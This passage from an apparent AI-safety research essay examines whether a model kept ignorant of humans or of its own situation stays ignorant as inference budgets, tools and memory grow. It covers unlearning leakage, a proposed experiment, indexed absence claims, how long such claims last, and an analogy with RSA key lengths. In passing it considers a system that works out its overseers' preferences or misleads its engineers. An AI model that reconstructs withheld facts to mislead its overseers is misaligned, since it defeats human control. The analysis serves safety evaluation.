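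The law explains why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests simulates an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. However, the law describes only tasks that some model solved, and individual tasks deviate from it considerably. Applying it also requires knowing how long the task would take a human. Nobody knows how long a person who had never heard of human beings would take to infer their psychology from engineering tables, so the law can't be used to estimate how many tokens a model would need to do it.

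### Where more tokens stop helping

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and hundreds of times more tokens barely raised them. AISI concludes that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running a program, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

In Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers raised scores by 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was correct, but by only 9.3 points when they did not. But telling a model that an answer is wrong also gives it information. If someone asks a model how many fingers people have and rejects every number except ten, the model will reach ten without working out anything about people. Such feedback is realistic in a test only if the model would also get it in use, as it does when it can run its own code.

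A lack of feedback may not fully explain the HealthBench result. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, that the language model grading the answers may have missed further improvements, or that the set-up may not have suited the benchmark. Despite the flat curve, the models could improve on their first answer. Resubmitting helped, with most of the gain in the first three submissions, and ten separate attempts helped more.

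Feedback does not guarantee steady progress either. Mang's *Humans Still Beat AI in the Long Horizon* compared agents with people on a two-week programming contest from 2022. The agents could try a solution, observe the result and revise it, but they levelled off within 24 hours. The best human contestants kept improving for the full two weeks.

Predictions of a plateau can also be wrong. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls that METR's researchers expected scores on a set of machine-learning research tasks to level off quickly as they added attempts, but the scores kept rising when they collected more data. Single attempts usually did level off, but the tasks showed the agent its score, so a simple program could start new attempts and keep the best result.

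When a task provides no score, some method is needed to choose among the sampled answers. METR cites research by Brown and colleagues in which the samples included a correct answer more often as their number grew, but majority voting and automatic scoring stopped getting better at selecting it after several hundred samples.

### Exchanging training for inference

More inference can also partly replace training. This matters because a developer might hope that a small, lightly trained model would lack knowledge of the restricted domain. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared published results for models trained with different amounts of computation, and estimated that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) to perform equally well.

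The estimate comes from GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, the best models trained with around 10²⁵ operations needed about 111,000 tokens, and those trained with around 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. That is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, so the published 1.4 seems slightly too high. Both values fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of one to two orders. A token from a smaller model usually takes less computation, so the increase in computation may be smaller than the increase in tokens.

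In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any given budget. How much a model gains from each extra token also depends on the task. OpenAI released two models together, and the larger gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller on a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller gained more on a set of customer-service tasks.

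Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers, may have a different rate. Toby Ord observed, according to the research group Epoch AI, that a hundred times more inference raised scores on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more of this training raised them only from about 33% to 66%. Epoch AI's author hesitates to conclude much from a few points on graphs whose axes have no numbers.

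### From tasks to facts

These results apply best to facts that a model can derive and check. A model trying to break into a practice network can test a password to see whether it works, but it may not be able to check from its weights alone whether it has correctly guessed which language its operators speak.

Zhao and colleagues found that longer reasoning rarely improves the recall of facts. They also tested GPT-5-mini on questions whose answers are hard to find. When the model had a search tool, more computation raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged but increased the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

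They also derive a limit from a theorem known as Fano's inequality. If an answer is equally likely to be any of m possibilities, and the model contains I bits of information about it, then

accuracy ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ m.

Suppose the question is which of 1,024 companies trained the model. Log₂ m is then 10, so the model needs at least 5 bits of information to be right 60% of the time. With no information, the formula allows an accuracy of up to 10%, although guessing would achieve only about 0.1%. The formula does not include the number of tokens, so a larger budget can't raise the limit.

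Sampling many answers can make it look as though a larger inference budget adds knowledge. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked a small model about invented authors after applying various unlearning methods, including NPO and BLUR-NPO. The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one sampled answer was correct.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
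|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| After NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| After BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Never trained on the facts | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |

The model that had never seen the facts still answered 62.2% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts. Some answers, such as an author's main subject, are easy to guess. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) also found correct answers from such a model, and suggests that it may infer them from similar facts about the other authors. With 128 attempts, a model can also include the right answer just by listing many possibilities, and someone who sees only the answers can't tell which are right.

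The last row is therefore a better baseline than zero. With 128 answers, the model treated with NPO scores about 12 points above this baseline, which suggests that some of the removed facts survived. The model treated with BLUR-NPO scores below it, so it answers correctly less often than a model that never learned the facts, which may mean it also suppresses reasonable guesses.

Algorithms are a better test of derivation because a computer can check the result. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made three models with 4 to 12 billion weights unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time. The models then had to solve problems that required the missing algorithm, with 128 trials per algorithm and an interpreter to run their code. Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any of the models.

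After a failed trial, the unlearned model also critiqued its own attempt. Without this criticism, the models wrote less and less and gave up. With it, they kept trying and succeeded more often, but they recovered no additional algorithms in the comparison Zhao, Luo and colleagues ran. Step-by-step hints let the two models that reason before answering recover all 20 algorithms at least once, so unlearning had not destroyed their ability to write the code. Failing 128 trials doesn't rule out success on a larger budget. If the trials were independent, a model with a 2% success rate per trial would fail all 128 about one time in 13.

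### An experiment on withheld knowledge of humans

No published study appears to have varied the inference budget of a model from which developers had withheld knowledge of humans or of the model itself, though one may exist. Researchers could use the methods above to run such a study.

Developers could train one model on mathematics and engineering data after filtering out material about people, and a second on the unfiltered data. They would then ask both models about three kinds of facts: those that follow from mathematics (such as the odds of a shared birthday), those that leave traces in technical data (such as the number of fingers people have), and arbitrary ones (such as the name of the company that trained the model).

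The developers would give each question to fresh copies of the model with budgets of 1,000, 10,000 and so on up to 10 million tokens, and tell each copy its budget. They would repeat the whole series with no tools, with code execution on an isolated machine, and with a fixed library of documents. The model would have to give one final answer or decline, without being told whether it was right. The developers would record correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, as Zhao and colleagues recommend, because a model that only guesses more often can otherwise seem to have learned something.

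The developers could test whether the model derived the answer "ten fingers" or recalled it from a document that the filter missed. They would train a third model on altered data, in which every table uses base twelve and gloves have six finger sleeves. A model that reasons from the tables should answer "twelve", while one that recalls a leaked fact should still answer "ten". This partly answers Christiano's objection that there is only one human species to test with. The test works only for traces that the developers know about and can change consistently.

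Facts about a model's own situation are easier to vary. Developers could randomly choose the name of the machine for each run, or whether the run counts as a test, and compare the model's accuracy with chance. Without tools or clues in the input, accuracy should stay at chance however long the model reasons. If it rises, something in the set-up reveals the answer.

A hundred questions with five attempts each at 10 million tokens would use at most 5 billion tokens per toolset. At the average price AISI paid for its cybersecurity runs, that is about $1,000. Training the three models would cost far more. They would also have to be capable enough to use a large token budget, because a weak model might fail at 10 million tokens only because it can't reason for that long. Its flat curve would then be little evidence of what a stronger model could infer from the same data.

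## What an absence claim must state, and how long it lasts

Suppose a company runs such an experiment, and its model fails to work out how many fingers people have. The company still can't simply say that the model does not know, because a customer may allow more tokens, attach a file or word the question differently. An indexed absence claim states the conditions:

*Model M, given inputs I and toolset T and spending at most b, answers question q correctly with probability no higher than p.*

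### A claim about fingers

For the model trained on arithmetic and engineering tables, the company might fill in the claim like this (the numbers are invented):

- M is version 1 of the weights, with no further training.
- I is the question alone, in any of 50 wordings that do not contain the answer.
- T is a program interpreter on an isolated machine with no other files.
- b is one million tokens per attempt.
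- q is "How many fingers do your makers have?" The model gives one final answer, and nobody tells it whether the answer is right.
- p is 20%.

If a model that knows nothing about hands answers "ten" to 15% of unrelated questions about quantity, it will sometimes be right by accident. A limit below 15% would therefore probably be wrong, even though a limit of 20% may seem high.

The company also needs enough attempts to support the figure. If 12 of 100 attempts are correct, the company can be 95% confident that the true probability is below about 19%. If one of ten is correct, the true probability could be as high as 39% at the same confidence level.

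In this example, b applies to a single attempt. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 89%. Repeated attempts help only a person who can recognise the right answer, but the company should still say whether b limits each attempt or all of them together.

After some changes, but not all, the company's tests no longer support the claim. The model may still not know the answer, but the company has to test it again.

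| Change | Do the tests still support the claim? |
|---|---|
| A customer allows 100,000 tokens instead of a million | Yes, if the company also tested small budgets |
| A customer removes the interpreter | Yes, if the company also tested the model without it |
| The price of tokens halves | Yes if b is in tokens, no if it is in dollars |
| The developer trains the model further | No, because M has changed |
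| A customer adds a file, or a memory of earlier conversations | No, because I has changed |
| Software tells the model whether its answer is right | No, because this gives it new information |
| A customer lets several copies exchange messages | No, unless the company tested this arrangement |

The conditions in the first two rows are necessary because less computation does not always mean fewer correct answers. Yoon and colleagues found that an unlearned model produced many of the answers it had given before unlearning when they forced it to skip its reasoning.

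### Three positions

One view is that every absence claim should have such an index. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe a similar change in how developers test for dangerous abilities. Developers increasingly ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" instead of asking what a model is capable of. The team doubts that developers can anticipate everything users will get from a model, even with this narrower question.

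Indexing is also laborious, since four toolsets, five budgets and three sets of inputs already make 60 conditions for each question. And people who repeat the claim will tend to drop the conditions, shortening "does not work it out within a million tokens" to "does not know".

A developer could instead claim only that the weights do not store a fact, and leave whoever builds the deployed system to assess reconstruction. This suits results like those in *Deep Ignorance*, where the filtered models could not recall the biology but could read it in an abstract. If the weights are fixed, the claim also does not expire, because cheaper tokens cannot add a fact to them. A better prompt may still show that the fact was stored all along.

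Goemans and colleagues partly support this division of work. They think a system's provider is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility when the system is much more capable than the model inside it. But they still expect the model's developer to assess ordinary tools and larger inference budgets, and they admit that the relevant providers are hard to identify among so many. If the developer publishes the weights, there may be no provider to hold responsible.

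The result of a test for stored facts also depends on its budget, such as how many tokens the model may output. Gemini-2.5-Flash named the tenth king of Nepal only after the names of other kings were in its context, so a developer who allowed one token of output would have wrongly concluded that the model had not stored the name. A claim that a fact is not stored must therefore state how hard the developer tried to elicit it.

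Christiano preferred not to rely on an AI's ignorance but to use safeguards that work even if it understands people well, because AI systems get better at inferring the same hidden facts. This avoids the problem of expiry, but the safeguards must work against a well-informed system, and existing safeguards are imperfect too. Ignorance may also be needed only briefly. If the transit system takes a week to produce a design and the engineers then shut it down, it does not matter whether the same weights could work out the engineers' preferences in a year.

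Indexing is the best general rule of the three, because engineers need to know what the whole system can work out in the time it has. A claim about storage is enough when a developer hands weights to someone who will test the complete system. If a single failure would be irreversible, the system's ignorance should be at most an extra layer of protection, since one overlooked file can remove it.

### Reporting practice and proposals

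The single budget that evaluators choose for a safety test is often small. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) put the typical cost of a safety evaluation below $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million on inference, at least 100,000 times as much.

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, the AI researcher Noam Brown argues that single scores obscure trends that matter for safety. He proposes plotting performance against computation and revising companies' preparedness frameworks (their rules for handling dangerous capabilities) to account for high but realistic spending. A Hugging Face article by Tommaso Cerruti comes closest to the indexed claim because, according to Plushcap's summary, it recommends labelling safety claims with the conditions under which they apply.

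McFadyen and colleagues add that evaluators should document how many answers a model may submit and what feedback it gets, and should compare models at the same budgets. They also offer a way to decide whether a curve has levelled off. If y(c) is the score at the largest budget tested, c, the remaining growth is

[y(c) − y(c/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak if it is below 1. A model that scores 41% with 5 million tokens and 42% with 10 million has a remaining growth of 3.3, so the test stopped too early. By this measure, all six models they tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, and all ten models on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million.

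AISI is developing a related standard called "minimum informative budgets", which involves checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget increases. This would help distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that ran out of tokens.

Both methods work better for a large set of tasks than for a single fact. A model that never names the right number of fingers scores 0% at both 5 million and 10 million tokens, so its remaining growth is zero, but it might still succeed at 100 million. Models solved some of AISI's tasks only after the budget passed 10 million. A developer can reduce this problem by testing many facts of increasing difficulty, so that success on the easier ones gives some warning before the model succeeds on the harder ones.

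Goemans and colleagues suggest that, after release, developers watch public leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new ways to get more out of a model, and then test it again. They think forecasts are most promising for the effect of larger inference budgets. The effect of new tools is harder to extrapolate, and even the present effect of restricted material, such as classified data, is difficult to estimate.

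### How long a computational absence lasts

A test at budget b does not show what happens above b. Suppose that success would take a larger budget, b*. Each year, the budget people can afford grows by a factor g, and the budget needed for success shrinks by a factor h. After t years, people can afford b × gᵗ and need b*/hᵗ. The two are equal when (g × h)ᵗ = b*/b, so the claim lasts

t = ln(b*/b) / ln(g × h) years.

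Suppose b* is 20 times b. If g × h is 10, the claim lasts 1.3 years, and if g × h is 3, it lasts 2.7 years. Because the duration depends on the logarithm of the gap, increasing the gap from 20 to 400 only doubles these figures.

An absence claim can expire even if it remains true. "Version 1 fails with a million tokens" may always be true, but it will no longer reassure anyone once customers routinely allow 20 million tokens.

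### Prices and budgets in 2026

The unit chosen for b affects both g and h. If b is in dollars, a fall in token prices reduces the budget needed, so it belongs in h. If b is in tokens, the same fall increases the budget people can afford, so it belongs in g. Counting it in both would make claims seem to expire sooner than they do.

Epoch AI gives an example of how much token counts and dollar costs can diverge. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Token use fell almost ninefold in eight months, but the cost fell only about threefold because the newer model's tokens were more expensive.

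One estimate, from Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, is that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 13 a year across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Scoring 75% on a set of difficult science questions cost about 30 cents per question in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest at first, by a factor of 75 a year, slowing to a factor of 4.7 a year after two years.

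Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower price decline for the best-value models, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their more exact figure of 3.22 for algorithms (90% confidence interval 1.54 to 6.75), and about 1.3 for hardware. Ruiloba Portilla calculated a median price decline by a factor of 73 a year for a different collection of tests. That estimate is very uncertain, since a weighted average of the same data gave 32,000, or 27 without one outlying group.

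The table applies these rates to a gap of 20, and assumes that people's budgets in dollars do not grow.

| Source of the fall in cost | Yearly factor | Claim lasts (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware alone | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Better algorithms alone (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3 | 2.7 |
| All causes (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5 to 10 | 1.9 to 1.3 |
| All causes (Roodman and Bye) | 13 | 1.2 |
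| All causes (Ruiloba Portilla) | 73 | 0.7 |

The faster rates include the effect of replacing old models with new ones, so they suit a broad claim, such as "no model trained on these tables can work out how many fingers people have". A claim about one fixed set of weights may last considerably longer, because only cheaper hardware, lower prices and better ways of running or prompting those weights affect it.

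But a supplier can change its prices at any time. Woolf (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna on June 26 at $6 per million output tokens and cut the price to $1.20 on July 30. After the cut, $100 bought 83 million output tokens instead of 17 million. Anyone who had stated a claim about Luna in dollars would have had to retest it after five weeks.

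Average prices are falling as well. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that one index of token prices fell from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to below $1 in October. Part of the decline comes from customers switching to cheaper models, so the index does not measure the price of any one model.

The growth of budgets, g, is harder to estimate. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If each year budgets tripled and costs fell 13-fold, a 20-fold gap would close in about ten months. Yet Phillips also reports that businesses' spending on tokens was flat in August and September 2026, even as they used more. Use has room to grow further, since the total capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

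All the estimates of h are limited to scores that some model has already reached, while an absence claim concerns an answer that the model has failed to reach. Nobody has measured how quickly the cost of inferring human psychology from engineering tables is falling, because nobody has recorded a model doing it.

### When nobody knows the budget needed

For the same reason, b* is usually unknown. A failed test shows only that b* is larger than b. The model might need twice as many tokens to find the answer, or a billion times as many, or it might never find it.

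A developer can still choose a safety margin. Suppose customers may use at most 500,000 tokens, and the developer tests the model with up to 10 million. If the model fails even then, b* is at least 20 times the customer limit. With g × h at 10, the claim should last at least 1.3 years, provided costs and budgets really change at that rate.

To cover three years at that rate, the company would need a margin of 1,000, or 500 million tokens per attempt. At $1 per million tokens, a hundred attempts would cost about $50,000. The result would also depend on whether the model can use that many tokens well.

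If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can also enforce the limit of 500,000 tokens, so customers can't use more even if tokens become cheaper. It can't enforce the limit once the weights are public or stolen. Anyone with a copy can then wait until computing is cheap enough for them to afford to exceed it.

The formula assumes gradual change, but a new tool takes effect at once. If a customer connects the model to a library that contains a first-aid manual, the tokens needed to find the number of fingers may drop from billions to a few hundred on the same day.

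A new method can also make a model more capable without giving it any new information. Goemans and colleagues cite recursive self-aggregation, a technique with which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also note that once someone works out how to build a more effective system around a model, the method spreads freely. An absence claim should therefore include a review date and list the events that require a new test, such as the release of a new tool.

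### Key lengths in cryptography

Cryptographers have long made claims that hold only for a limited time. In RSA, a public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can factor that product can work out the private key and read the encrypted messages. A key's length is the number of binary digits in the product, and longer keys take more work to break.

In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul recommended key lengths for each year up to 2050. They assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every 18 months, that attackers' budgets would double every ten years, and that better methods would halve the work of factoring every 18 months. These assumptions make g × h about 2.7 a year, so a gap of 20 would last three years.

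The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020 until it was broken twice in 16 days in September 2026, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). First, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number. *New RSA number factored* estimates that breaking a key of this length is about as hard as breaking a symmetric cipher with a 74-bit key. Then, in *RSA-896*, Stephen Weis (2026) announced the two factors of an 896-bit number, which he had found with Claude's help.

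Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that the second factorisation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. A GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year, so this equals about 1,100 processors running for ten days. The website *Is RSA broken?* attributes the records to better engineering rather than new mathematics, since people adapted a known method to run on graphics processors. The formula would not have predicted six years without a record followed by two in the same month.

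According to an extrapolation on *Is RSA broken?*, factoring one of the 2048-bit keys in common use would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times as much work as factoring RSA-896. At Lenstra and Verheul's rate, a factor of 2.7 a year, that gap would take about 24 years to close. It would take about 17 years for an attacker who can already do 1,000 times as much work as the September effort.

The US standards body NIST has set earlier dates. According to *Is RSA broken?*, NIST will deprecate RSA, or advise against its further use, in 2030 and disallow it in 2035. The main reason is a possible new tool, a large quantum computer, which could factor such numbers far faster than ordinary computers. Nobody knows when that tool will arrive, so it would be risky to rely on a schedule based only on the price of ordinary computing.

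An attacker may also avoid the protected problem altogether. *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (2026) describes an attack that forges certain digital signatures without factoring the key. The attack took 1,380 years of processor time for a 1024-bit key, and works only on signatures without the usual padding. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers later reduced the resources needed for such forgeries, and found a way to factor keys of that length with fewer resources. Similarly, the transit system might mislead the engineers without working out the fact about them that its developers withheld.

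The comparison with absence claims fails in several respects. Cryptographers know the best public method for factoring and can estimate how much work it takes for any key length, but no one has a comparable method for inferring what engineers find persuasive, so b* can't be calculated. The challenge numbers also give a public record of progress on easier versions of the factoring problem, and there is no such record for withheld facts about people.

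Scientific American explains that anyone can confirm a claimed factor of a number by dividing. A model that suspects the engineers always skip the appendix can't confirm this without observing them. This favours the developer, because the model may reach the right answer and have no reason to prefer it to a wrong one.

When computers get faster, a cryptographer can choose a longer key, but the developer must remove more of the evidence or restrict the tools.

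### Absences that more computing cannot end

An informational absence has no b*. If the company chooses the name of the model's server at random after training and keeps it out of everything the model receives, the model cannot guess it better than chance at any budget. The company knows this from how it chose the name, so it doesn't need a test, although one could reveal a mistake such as a configuration file that contains the name.

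Facts about people seldom have such a clear history. To claim that nothing in the weights indicates which language the operators speak, the company would need to search the training data for that language and for less direct evidence, such as date formats or decimal commas. If the evidence narrows the language down to four equally likely ones, more computation can raise the model's accuracy to 25% but no further. A claim with p at 25% would hold at any budget, but one with p at 5% might fail as the budget grows.

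New inputs can invalidate even these claims without stating the fact outright. Identifying one company among 1,024 equally likely ones takes ten bits of information. If each message from a user carries a tenth of a bit about the company, and the messages don't repeat the same clues, a hundred messages carry enough to identify it. A model that remembers past conversations can combine those clues, while one that starts afresh with each message never has more than a tenth of a bit. The inputs listed in the claim must therefore include everything the model can still consult, not only the current question.

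Learning after release would make this harder to control. Goemans and colleagues note that most current language models keep the same weights in use, partly because training them on new tasks often makes them worse at old ones. If developers overcome this problem, a model could store what it reads each day in its weights, and a claim about version 1 would soon describe weights no longer in use. In the transit system, even a model with fixed weights could gain the missing knowledge if it had an inbox. One email in which an engineer explains why the team liked the previous design could give the model information that it could not work out from its engineering tables with any amount of computing.
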